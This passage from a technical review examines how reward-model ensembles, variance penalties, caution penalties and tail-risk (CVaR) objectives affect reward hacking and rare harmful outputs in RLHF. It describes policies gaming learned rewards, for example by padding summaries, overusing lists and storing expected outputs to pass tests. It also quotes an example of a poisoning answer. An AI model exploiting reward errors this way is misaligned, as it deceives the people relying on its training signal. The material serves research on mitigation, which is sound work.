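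Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for pessimistic training has this structure. They also exploited the extra margin to construct problems in which maximising the best-fitting reward never becomes reliable. A Bayesian could answer that such worst cases are improbable and that a rule should do well on average. The developer's choice then depends on whether she trusts her prior enough to accept occasional large failures in return for a better average.

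The guarantee also requires the margin to be valid. Under their assumptions, Zhu and colleagues can derive a valid margin from the comparison data, but an ensemble's spread has no such derivation. If all five models overrate the same exploit, the margin computed from their disagreement is too small, and the first inequality can fail for the policy that training selects.

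## How well pessimism prevents reward hacking

Whether the members of an ensemble disagree about the responses that training exploits depends heavily on where their errors come from.

### A simulation with a known true reward

Measuring reward hacking requires knowing the true quality of the policy's responses, and asking people to judge so many is expensive. Coste and colleagues instead treated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, as true quality. They used this "gold" model to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then trained much smaller reward models (44 million parameters in the main runs) on those labels. The policy was Pythia 1.4B, an open language model. Because human annotators often disagree, Coste and colleagues also ran the experiment with 25% of the labels flipped. In this setup, hacking appears as a gold score that falls while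 the small models' score keeps rising.

The first experiments used best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500. The KL divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 8.4 at the largest n. When the minimum or the variance rule combined the five scores, the gold score never declined, even with noisy labels. With the plain mean, it did decline under noisy labels. All three rules ended with higher gold scores than the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Pessimism alone can't explain these gains, because the plain mean also improved on the single model, and averaging five scores cancels some of the error peculiar to each model. Pessimism added protection against the late decline seen with the plain mean under noisy labels.

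Under PPO, both pessimistic rules reduced the decline in the gold score, but they stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the policy's final quality. With noisy labels, the ensemble mean gave its best result at a weight of 0.1. An ensemble can therefore replace much of the KL penalty, which lets the policy move further from the reference.

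The spread of the reward models' scores during PPO helps explain why the rules performed differently. With noisy labels, training on the mean raised the variance among the five models' scores about 2.5 times, so the policy was moving towards responses that they scored less consistently. Training with a variance penalty of weight 0.1 raised the variance by only about 20%. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth model helped little. The pessimistic rules still outperformed a single reward model when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

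This design favours ensembles. Flipped labels add noise, but they don't push all five reward models towards the same feature, the way a consistent bias among annotators would. And because the gold model defines quality, any bias it has, such as scoring long answers too highly, can't count as an error.

### Human comparisons and different pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on human comparisons and came to a less favourable conclusion. They suspected that ensemble members built on the same pretrained language model are too alike. To test this, they pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for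 each task and size.

The 25 largest reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 points higher than a random summary, while other models with the same pretraining scored the pick 1.96 points higher and models with different pretraining only 1.68. Reward models that share a pretrained base therefore repeat more of each other's errors, and an ensemble of them understates the uncertainty of a high score.

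The next table gives results for best-of-n sampling, with 64 candidate summaries or 32 candidate dialogue replies. Each figure is the share of prompts on which a larger reward model, T5-XXL, scored the selected response above one from the reference policy. Every ensemble has five members.

| Reward used for selection | Summaries, 220M | Summaries, 3B | Dialogue, 220M | Dialogue, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
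| Single reward model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 72.7% | 77.9% |
| Same pretraining, mean | 70.0% | 87.3% | 74.1% | 80.5% |
| Different pretraining, mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 75.2% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining, minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 74.1% | 79.2% |

Varying the pretraining helped in every column, but taking the minimum beat taking the mean only for summaries with the smallest reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance was a bigger problem in that setting. The result fits the earlier simulation, where the mean failed when small reward models learned from noisy labels. As reward models become more accurate, pessimism has less random error to correct, and its rejection of good responses matters more.

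Reinforcement learning moves a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does, and even the more varied ensembles failed under reinforcement learning when they used the smallest reward models. The figures below are average T5-XXL scores for dialogue policies trained with 220-million-parameter reward models.

| Reward used in training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
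| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Same pretraining, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Different pretraining, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

A lower KL weight lets the policy score higher on the reward model. In every row, lowering the weight from 0.05 to 0.025 reduced the score from the larger model, which indicates reward hacking. Different pretraining made this drop much smaller. Subtracting the standard deviation made the drop larger again, although on summaries this rule did better than the mean at some KL weights and worse at others.

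T5-XXL was again trained on the same comparisons as the reward models it evaluated, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM-2-Large, a general language model that was not trained on those comparisons. Its ratings confirmed the ensembles' advantage over single models but showed more hacking in the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### Errors that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the policies' writing and found five habits that the ensembles had not prevented:

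- In dialogue, the share of replies formatted as lists rose to about 50%, from about 8% in the human comparison data.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied passages about twice as long from the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- Those summaries also left out numbers.

The length of summaries shows most clearly how this happens. Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, so each reward model could learn to give credit for length. Suppose that three models add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for each extra sentence, even if it is worthless. Each extra sentence then raises the mean score by 1 point, the mean minus one standard deviation by 0.92, and the minimum by 0.9, so even the minimum rewards padding without limit. The minimum would stop rewarding padding only if at least one model gave no credit for length.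 Under the variance rule, the score eventually falls because variance grows with the square of the number of extra sentences, but with a weight of 0.5 it keeps rising up to 150 extra sentences.

Disagreement among the reward models can grow as the policy leaves the training data, but too slowly to offset the extra reward. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to be informative about close decisions but overconfident far from their training examples. A policy can move to a region where all the models extrapolate the same mistake. Varying the pretraining helps if the mistake comes from the features that one pretrained model supplies, but it can't remove a preference present in the comparison data.

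Lists are a less clear case. They made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies, so the annotators showed no obvious preference for them. Their share reached 50% in policies trained on three of the five individual reward models, and in the policy trained on the mean of all five. Taking the minimum of the five rewards might have limited the increase if the other two models scored lists lower. Eisenstein and colleagues tracked these habits only for ensembles that used the mean, so their examples are more direct evidence that averaging fails than that every pessimistic rule would.

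The short summaries have a different cause. Here the reward models predicted whether the source article supported a summary, and an article usually supports a brief, vague one. Correct predictions could still produce a bad summariser because the reward left out informativeness, and there was no uncertainty for an ensemble to detect. Ensembles brought only small improvements on this task, and different pretraining made little difference.

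A defence that doesn't rely on disagreement can work against some of these errors. For example, Wang and colleagues put a ceiling on each response's reward, which reduced list formatting on the same dialogue data.

### A KL penalty weighted by variance

Banerjee and Gopalan use disagreement to decide how far the policy may move. Their method, variance-aware policy optimisation, leaves the reward unchanged and multiplies each response's part of the KL penalty by the variance of its scores. The policy maximises

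E_y[μ(y) − β σ²(y) log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))],

with μ(y) and σ²(y) computed from ten reward models.

They state that the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(μ/(βσ²)), and compare the exponent to the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to weigh an asset's return against its risk. This formula can't be right in general. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but it changes the formula's answer whenever the variances differ. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

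log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) = (μ(y) − ν)/(βσ²(y)) − 1,

where the constant ν makes the probabilities for the prompt sum to 1. Suppose two responses have equal mean scores, equal reference probabilities, and variances of 1 and 4. With β = 1, the best policy gives the less disputed response 74% of the time, whatever the common score. The printed formula gives 68% if that score is 1, 50% if it is 0 and 32% if it is −1. The objective itself is thus cautious about disputed responses, as Banerjee and Gopalan intended, even though their solution to it is wrong.

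In simulations, weighting by variance helped more when the variances differed more between responses. When they ranged from 3 to 100, weighting cut the standard deviation of the policy's true reward from 0.13 to 0.04. When they ranged only from 70 to 100, it cut the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.12.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) tested the method by training 80 policies with it and 80 with an ordinary KL penalty. In the first test, the policy was GPT-2, the training reward came from ten reward models based on Gemma 2B, and a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the results. The average scores, 0.34 with the method and 0.31 without it, were statistically indistinguishable. The method reduced the variance between policies from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share of policies that scored below the reference policy from 29% to 5%.

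Banerjee and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a different source of uncertainty. A large language model rated the aesthetic value of each text with an interval on a scale from 1 to 100, and was told to give a wider interval if people were likely to disagree. The training reward was a random draw from the interval, and the "true" reward was its midpoint. The share of policies below the reference fell from 36% to 7% in the best of these tests and from 29% to 24% in the weakest. But because the training reward and the midpoint come from the same judge, these tests measure only protection against random noise, not against bias in the judge.

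Some of the method's apparent benefit may also come from a stronger KL penalty. In the published algorithm, the ordinary penalty has a weight of 1 and the variance-aware penalty a weight of σ². An interval 20 points wide has a variance of 33, which makes the penalty 33 times as strong. Policies that stay closer to the reference vary less from one training run to the next, whether or not the variances identify the right responses. A fairer test would compare the two methods at the same KL divergence.

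Variance-aware optimisation can't detect an error that all the reward models share, and it may make the effect of that error worse. Its supporting theorems assume that each estimated reward equals the true reward plus an independent error that averages to zero. If the reward models agree on a mistaken score, the variance is low, so the penalty for moving towards that response is low too. Suppose the reference policy gives an honest answer 95% of the time and an exploit 5%, with mean scores of 1 and 4. With β = 1 and the ordinary KL penalty, the exploit's share rises to 51%. If the scores have variances of 1 for the honest answer and 0.1 for the exploit, the exploit's share rises to 97% under the variance-weighted penalty. A developer could prevent this by keeping a fixed KL penalty alongside the weighted one.

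### Penalising unfamiliar responses

A developer can also look for signs that a response is unlike those on which the reward model works well. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this with a single reward model. The reward model's internal layers turn a prompt and response into a vector of features. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce that vector by training on typical responses sampled from the policy. Its error should be small on familiar kinds of text and larger on others, so the method subtracts the weighted squared error from the reward. Earlier researchers added the same error to the reward to encourage agents to explore unfamiliar situations, which is called *curiosity*. Yu and colleagues call their penalty *caution*.

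They tested pessimism on best-of-n sampling with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to 512 responses per question. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard also includes problems outside mathematics. Each table cell gives the best accuracy at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512.

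| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Reward model and caution | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

With the reward model alone, sampling more responses eventually made the selected answers worse on all three sets. Caution removed most of that decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, the reward model was so poor that the best results came from ignoring it and choosing the response with the smallest prediction error. These sets therefore give little support to the idea of correcting a useful reward with a penalty, though they do show that familiarity is some evidence of correctness.

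In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a word problem near the top of 1,000 responses. The solution lacked the answer line that the instructions required, and the penalty lowered it to 996th. This suggests that the predictor responds partly to format, so some of the gain may come from choosing responses in the expected format, which correct solutions also tend to follow.

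With caution, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 samples was 81.0% when the predictor was trained to reproduce the reward model's features, but at most 74.9% when it had to reproduce the output of a random network instead. More elaborate predictors reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but led to worse answers being selected. Yu and colleagues think that these predictors also learned to reproduce the features of unfamiliar responses, so prediction error no longer distinguished them from familiar ones.

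In principle, caution can catch an error that every member of an ensemble makes, because it doesn't depend on disagreement. If a policy finds a strange text that five reward models all overrate, the predictor may still fail to reproduce the text's features. The main experiments include no ensemble, so they don't show whether caution catches errors that disagreement misses. Caution would probably miss an exploit that is already common. If 8% of the policy's ordinary replies are lists, the predictor is trained on many lists and should reproduce their features well. Caution would also penalise a correct solution that takes an unusual approach.

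Yu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with a linear true reward and strong assumptions, caution beats ordinary best-of-n by a margin that grows at least as fast as √log n. Neither the theorem nor the experiments cover reinforcement learning, where a policy could learn to produce text with a high reward and a small prediction error.

### Conservative training before reward optimisation

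Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that conservative training can increase later reward hacking. By conservative they mean staying near the reference policy, which doesn't require uncertainty about a reward model. They trained Qwen3-14B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to human comparisons without a separate reward model, using values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38 for β, the parameter that acts as the KL weight. They then trained each resulting policy further, on mathematics problems, to maximise the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models. Because the reward was the mean, the experiment didn't test pessimism about the reward model.

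The measure of hacking divides the reward-model score and the true accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the accuracy from the score, and adds up the positive differences over training. The totals were 31, 43 and 146, and the most conservative starting policy had the highest total.

These results are weak evidence for a general effect. Sahoo and colleagues report the perfect ordering of three values as statistically significant at the 5% level, but three values fall into a given order by chance one time in six. The measure is also unstable. In the run with the lowest β, the difference reached about −3 million, which is possible only if it was divided by a starting value very close to zero. Negative differences don't count towards the total, so this instability may have made that run look safer than it was. The KL weight in the second stage also depended on β, so the three runs differed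 in more than their starting policies.

The proposed mechanism has problems too. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes a policy's responses less varied, which leaves it with fewer ways to improve except by exploiting the reward model. But the three policies had almost the same entropy (about 0.81 to 0.82), a measure of how varied their output was. The researchers claim in the main text that entropy falls as β rises, but they conclude in the appendix proof that entropy rises. They also argue that conservative policies write responses unlike the reward models' training data, but by their own measurements, responses from the more conservative policies were slightly closer to that data.

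The reward models disagreed more about the responses of the more conservative policies, even though those responses were closer to the training data. If that holds up in a larger experiment, distance from the reference policy or the training data would be a poor substitute for measuring an ensemble's disagreement. A pessimistic reward might also have reduced the hacking in the second stage, but Sahoo and colleagues did not try one.

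### How far these results reach

The evidence for ensembles is strongest when reward models are small or their labels are noisy. The largest policy that these experiments trained with any form of pessimism is Mistral-7B, and its uncertainty estimates came from a prompted judge. None of the experiments trained an agent on long tasks with tools, where one reward may depend on hundreds of actions. Coste and colleagues called for tests on larger models. They also left open whether ensembles help when developers keep collecting comparisons and retraining the reward model. As the policy begins to exploit errors shared across the ensemble, this retraining could correct some of them.

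The choice of judge also limits what these results show. Most of the tests with preference rewards used a larger reward model or a language model, rather than people, to judge the outputs. Such a judge may give high scores to the same superficial features as the reward models used in training, and so miss the same errors that an ensemble misses. Counting lists and copied passages avoids this problem, but Eisenstein and colleagues could do so only because they knew which patterns to look for.

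For some tasks, the reward comes from a program instead of a learned model. A coding task may give a reward of 1 if a solution passes a set of tests and 0 if it doesn't. If the tests check only three inputs, a solution that stores the three expected outputs also earns 1. Running the same tests five times gives five identical scores, so the variance is zero and the minimum is still 1. Several independently written sets of tests could disagree about the solution, but only if at least one checks an input the others don't.

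## Rare harmful outputs

Suppose a reward model scores the outputs of two policies correctly. The risky policy earns a reward of 1 on 99% of its outputs and −8 on the other 1%, while the steady policy always earns 0.9. Which policy is preferred depends on the measure used to compare them.

| Measure | Risky policy | Steady policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Average log-sigmoid of the reward | −0.39 | −0.34 |
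| Mean reward over the worst 5% of outputs | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| Average minimum score in an ensemble whose members agree | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Average reward narrowly favours the risky policy. The log-sigmoid transform reverses the choice, mainly by reducing how much reward the safe policy gives up. The difference between 1 and 0.9 shrinks from 0.1 to 0.028, while the difference between 0.9 and −8 shrinks only from 8.9 to 7.7.

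The ensemble's members agree, so pessimism about the reward model makes no difference here, and the developer still picks the risky policy. That policy is risky because it sometimes gives a bad output, which the reward model already scores correctly.

### The tail average

The tail average, known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. The risky policy's worst 5% of outcomes are the 1% that score −8 and another 4% that score 1, so its tail average at α = 5% is (0.01 × (−8) + 0.04 × 1)/0.05 = −0.8. At α = 1% the tail average is −8, and at α = 100% it is the ordinary average.

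Both Chaudhary and colleagues and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* define it as the mean of all rewards at or below the α-quantile. That definition fails when many outcomes tie. The risky policy's 5% quantile is 1, and all its rewards are at or below 1, so the definition gives 0.91. A second formula, which *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning* uses for training, handles ties correctly:

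CVaR_α(R) = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[max(η − R, 0)] }.

For a fixed threshold η, the expression in braces is the average of a concave function of the reward,

u_η(r) = η − max(η − r, 0)/α.

The tail average transforms rewards with a function whose slope is 1/α below a threshold and zero above it, so the function is concave. The threshold is fitted to the policy's own rewards.

Raising the threshold η by a small amount ε adds ε to the first term and subtracts ε · P(R < η)/α through the second, so it increases the formula's value as long as less than a fraction α of outcomes lies below η. The best η is therefore the α-quantile, where the formula reduces to the mean of the tail. For the risky policy at α = 5%, η = 1 gives 1 − 20 × 0.01 × 9 = −0.8, while η = 0 gives −1.6 and η = 2 gives −19.8.

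The moving threshold also solves the problem of the unknown constant in each prompt's rewards. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards shifts the best threshold and the tail average by the same amount, so the choice between policies doesn't change. A developer who computes a separate tail average for each prompt therefore doesn't need a reference response to set the zero point.

### Training on the worst part of a batch

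Chaudhary and colleagues gradually narrow training to the lowest-scoring responses. In their film-review task, each of the 194 training steps generates a batch of 128 responses. The first 30 steps use the whole batch. After that, the algorithm discards a steadily larger share of each batch, starting with the highest-scoring responses. From step 185, it keeps only the lowest-scoring 52, or about 40% of the batch. In two other tasks, which use toxic text, the model must continue a passage without toxicity. For one of these, based on Wikipedia comments, the final share kept is 20%.

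The gradual start matters because a tail objective discards successful responses. Training on only the worst responses from the beginning would include few examples of good answers to hostile prompts. For the same reason, Chaudhary and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on positive or non-toxic text.

They compared their method with ordinary RLHF on GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). In the next table, "hard prompts" are prompts that score badly themselves, such as film review openings that score −2.5 or less. Higher scores are better. The first three rows average three training runs for each trained policy, and the other rows come from one run.

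| Model and task | Prompts | Before any fine-tuning | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, film reviews | Hard | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia comments | Hard | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| GPT-2, web text | Hard | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| GPT-2, web text | All | 3.58 | 4.29 | 4.58 |
| GPT-J, film reviews | Hard | −2.67 | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| GPT-J, film reviews | All | −0.06 | 1.01 | 1.24 |

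The gains on hard prompts are clearest in the two toxicity tasks. For film reviews with GPT-2, the gap of 0.72 is less certain because the standard deviations between runs were 0.37 for ordinary RLHF and 0.51 for the risk-averse version. The GPT-J run covered only 70% of the training data and used a fine-tuned GPT-2 as its reference policy because of limited memory.

Risk-averse training also raised average reward over all prompts. This is surprising because ordinary RLHF maximises average reward minus the KL penalty, so no policy can beat its exact optimum on that measure. Either the ordinary runs didn't reach that optimum, or the risk-averse policies gained reward by moving further from the reference policy.

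There is some evidence for the second explanation. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to a fixed set of good texts, was slightly higher after risk-averse training in every comparison. For GPT-2 on film reviews, narrowing the final tail from 40% to 20% raised both the average reward (from 1.57 to 1.76) and the perplexity (from 46.3 to 48.6). The training code adjusts β to steer the KL divergence towards a target, but the published settings limit the change in β to 0.26% per step. Starting from 0.2, β stays between 0.12 and 0.33 over 194 steps, which is too little change to guarantee that the trained models end up equally far from the reference model.

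The same classifiers supplied both the reward and the scores in the table, so the table can't reveal reward hacking. One prompt was a film review that called the film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved" and earned a positive score, although the result makes little sense as a review.

### Worst prompts and worst responses

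A low score may come from a hard prompt or from an unlucky response to an easy one. Chaudhary and colleagues rank all the responses in a batch together, so most responses in the low-scoring tail come from hard prompts.

Suppose half of all prompts are hostile and every reply to them scores −3. The other half are friendly, and replies to them score 2 with probability 90% and −2 with probability 10%. The worst 50% of the batch is then all replies to hostile prompts. Training on it does nothing to reduce the bad replies to friendly prompts, which a better policy could most clearly avoid. If the developer instead selects the worst 10% of replies to each prompt, the ones selected for friendly prompts are those that score −2.

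*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning* uses this version, with a separate tail for each prompt. It describes Chaudhary and colleagues' method as doing the same, but their published algorithm selects from the whole batch.

Ranking a whole batch also makes the unknown constants matter again. If the reward model scores every answer about tax law 5 points too low, those answers will be overrepresented in the tail. The classifiers in Chaudhary and colleagues' experiments avoid this, because a score of zero means a 50% probability of the desired label for any text.

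Either kind of tail can be appropriate, depending on the aim. A company that wants to reduce the total number of abusive replies may reasonably concentrate on the prompts that provoke them, while one that promises every user a reliable answer needs to consider the worst replies to each prompt. The hard-prompt scores in the table above fit the first aim better. They average one reply to each difficult prompt, so they reveal little about an outcome that occurs once in a thousand replies to the same prompt.

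### A policy with adjustable caution

The adjustable policy in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning* has five small sets of corrections to its attention weights, and a small network mixes them according to the user's chosen α. A second network predicts the threshold η from the prompt and α. Each training step samples 32 responses to each of eight prompts, then updates the policy and the threshold together. For Pythia-70M, a small open model, the corrections and the mixing network add about 1% more parameters. Writing α into the prompt instead gave weaker control.

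Training used α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and testing used the levels in between. The policy generated 64 responses to each test prompt, and the score was the mean over the worst ones. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on requests covering 19 categories of harm. A higher score means less harm according to a separate cost model.

| Policy | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
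|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.70 | −2.53 | −2.48 | −2.26 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues' method, α = 0.1 | 8.59 | 8.79 | 9.17 | 9.25 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues' method, α = 0.9 | 5.68 | 6.73 | 7.67 | 8.86 |
| Their method, trained separately for each column | 8.63 | 8.87 | 9.21 | 9.42 |
| One adjustable policy | 8.68 | 8.85 | 9.20 | 9.44 |

The adjustable policy matches the separately trained ones. But the policy trained only at α = 0.1 comes within 0.2 points of the adjustable policy in every column, so adjusting α brings little benefit on this task. The α = 0.1 policy also beats the one trained at α = 0.9 on the worst 80% of responses, which is close to the measure that training at α = 0.9 was meant to improve.

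The published numbers also have problems. For the untrained model, the prompted model and the five policies trained at a single level, the Pythia-2.8B results equal the Pythia-70M results plus a constant in all 84 cases. The constant is 0.05 on the harm task, 0.01 on film reviews and 0.005 on toxicity. The corresponding Llama results are all 0.11 to 0.13 higher than those for Pythia-70M. Results from separately trained models should not differ by such consistent amounts, since scores on the harm task typically vary by about 0.2 between runs.

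Some of the scores also cannot be tail averages. The Llama policy trained at α = 0.3 scores 7.12 over the worst 20% of responses, 8.83 over the worst 40% and 9.01 over the worst 60%. These figures imply a mean of 10.5 for responses ranked between 20% and 40%, but only 9.4 for those between 40% and 60%, which should score at least as high. Unless these patterns have an explanation, the larger models add little evidence.

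Two other tests give the method some support. Gemma 4 31B, used as an independent safety judge, rated the separately trained Pythia-70M policies safer than the adjustable one in only 52% to 56% of comparisons on the harm task. In the second test, the score over the worst 20% of responses fell from 8.55 to 6.12 as the α given to the policy rose from 0.16 to 0.46. An example with Pythia-2.8B illustrates such a change. Asked how to poison a boss, the policy refused at α = 0.2 and called the act illegal and dangerous. At α = 0.8, it still called the act illegal but added that anyone making a lethal poison should work under a licensed professional.

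The mathematical objective doesn't explain why α has this effect. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning* subtracts the KL penalty from each response's reward before taking the tail average. The quantity in the tail is therefore

G(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)].

Under the optimal policy of ordinary RLHF, the logarithm equals r(x, y)/β − log Z(x), so G(x, y) = β log Z(x) for every response. Since G is constant across responses, its tail average is also β log Z(x) at every α. No other policy does better, because a tail average never exceeds the mean and the mean of G never exceeds β log Z(x). The ordinary RLHF policy is therefore the optimum at every level of caution the user selects, provided the policy being trained is flexible enough to reach it.

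Any effect of α must then come from stopping training before the optimum, or from using a model that can't represent the optimum. Early in training, the policy is close to the reference, so G is nearly equal to the reward and the tail objective focuses training on low-scoring responses. To make the tail affect the optimum too, a developer can keep the KL penalty outside the CVaR and maximise CVaR_α(r) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). The argument that α doesn't change the optimum doesn't apply exactly to Chaudhary and colleagues' algorithm, which selects responses by their raw reward and subtracts the penalty afterwards.

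*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning* gives no rule for choosing α, but it recommends that high-stakes services restrict users to a tested range, because a high α reduces caution. The levels it tests are far from extreme. An output that occurs once in 1,000 responses has a weight of only 1% in a 10% tail, and a sample of 64 responses has about a 6% chance of including it.

### Steep and shallow concave functions

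A concave function doesn't necessarily suppress harm more than the raw reward does. What matters at a fixed KL weight is the transformed gap between a harmful response and an acceptable one. Training multiplies the odds of the harmful response over the acceptable one by exp(−gap/β). For responses that score −8 and 1, with β = 1 and the log-sigmoid's zero point at a score of 0, the multipliers are:

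| Reward used in training | Transformed gap | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 9 | 0.00012 |
| Log-sigmoid | 7.7 | 0.00046 |
| log(1 + r) above zero, 2r below | 16.7 | 0.00000006 |
| Tail function u_η with α = 50% and η = 1 | 18 | 0.00000002 |

The log-sigmoid's slope is never more than 1, so it can't widen the gap between two rewards. Relative to the acceptable response, the harmful one is nearly four times as common under the log-sigmoid as under the raw reward. The function that Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested has a slope of 2 below zero, and the tail function has a slope of 1/α below the threshold. Both make the harmful response rarer, relative to the acceptable one, than the raw reward does.

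The comparison between the log-sigmoid and the raw reward changes when both policies are equally far from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful answer with a score of −8 in 1% of cases, an ordinary answer with a score of 1 in 89%, and a good answer with a score of 4 in 10%. With the raw reward and β = 1, the optimal policy gives the good answer 69% of the time and the harmful one about once in 2.3 million replies. With the log-sigmoid and the same β, the optimal policy gives the good answer only 13% of the time and the harmful one about once in 220,000 replies. Its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.015, compared with 1.01 for the raw-reward policy.

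Lowering β to 0.098 gives the log-sigmoid's policy the same KL divergence and the same 69% share of good answers. The lower β magnifies every transformed gap about tenfold, including the large gap between the harmful answer and the others, so the harmful answer's probability falls below 10⁻³⁶. The direction of this effect matches Wang and colleagues' finding that, at matched KL, policies trained on the log-sigmoid gave fewer very low-scoring responses. A developer who adds the log-sigmoid but leaves β unchanged may get more harmful outputs.

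Probabilities like 10⁻³⁶ describe the exact optimum. Training only approaches that optimum, using a finite number of samples that contain few or no rare outputs.

### Outputs too rare to appear in training

An output with probability 1 in 100,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100,000 independent samples. Chaudhary and colleagues' film-review run generated fewer than 25,000 responses, so an output that rare would have a 78% chance of never appearing. A concave function can't directly penalise a response that was never sampled, however steep the function is.

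Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers a bad output's probability only after sampling that output. Without such a sample, the output becomes less likely only if other outputs become more likely or the policy generalises from similar ones. As the policy improves, it produces fewer bad outputs, so training has fewer opportunities to correct them.

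In a simplified model, progress slows as the worse of two responses becomes rarer. Suppose a policy chooses between two responses whose rewards differ by Δ, and training follows the exact gradient of average reward with respect to the two logits, without a KL penalty. If the worse response has probability p, its log-odds fall at a rate of 2p(1 − p)Δ. For small p, this means that 1/p grows at a nearly constant rate of 2Δ. Reducing p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 therefore takes ten times as long as reducing it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. A transform that doubles Δ halves both times but leaves their ratio unchanged.

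Zhao and colleagues address this by training a second language model, the sampler, to find bad outputs. Its target is the distribution

q\*(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(−λ r(x, y)),

which favours responses that have low rewards but are still plausible for the current policy. The same distribution appeared earlier as the imaginary adversary's choice in the entropic value. At λ = 1, the adversary raises the risky policy's harmful output from 1% to 99%. If that output had a probability of only 1 in 100,000, q\* would still give it 7.5% of the time, or about once in 13 samples.

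Each training step first uses ordinary reinforcement learning to raise the average reward on the policy's own samples. The algorithm then draws responses from the sampler, reweights them to correct for the sampler's imperfect match to q\*, and lowers the policy's probability of producing them. Zhao and colleagues keep training the sampler, because q\* changes whenever the policy does. Their loss penalises missing any region of q\*, so that the sampler finds many kinds of bad output.

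The second part lowers the log-probability of samples from q\*. This moves the policy in the same direction as the gradient of the entropic value, which is −1/λ times the average of ∇ log π(y | x) under q\*. Apart from sampling error, the method therefore maximises a weighted sum of the average reward and the entropic value for each prompt. It is risk-averse about output variability in the usual sense, and its main advance is a better way to estimate the tail.

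In the first experiment, DistilGPT2 completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. This limit let Zhao and colleagues calculate the exact total probability of completions that contained a token from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. With the sampler, the probability kept falling to a much lower level, while the average reward was almost the same.

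Two larger experiments used a mixture of adversarial and ordinary prompts. The first used SmolLM-135M-Instruct with up to 20 tokens of output, and counted an output as bad if it scored below −5 on a scale from roughly −7 to 7. The second used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with up to 100 tokens, and counted an output as bad if it scored below −7 on a scale from roughly −10 to 10. Zhao and colleagues plotted the share of bad outputs against average reward minus the KL penalty.

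In both experiments, training with the learned sampler gave a better trade-off than ordinary training when bad outputs were rare. It also did better than training on rewards that penalized low scores more heavily, and better than a version of the method that searched for bad outputs only among the policy's own samples. The last comparison is the most informative because it isolates the value of the learned sampler. Because the method needs samples from two models, it makes only half as many policy updates for the same number of samples.

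The policies were also somewhat harder to attack with automatically generated prompt endings, but this test used only ten prompts. In the main tests, each SmolLM policy produced 50,000 responses and each Llama policy 10,000, which is too few to reliably measure a failure rate of one in a million.

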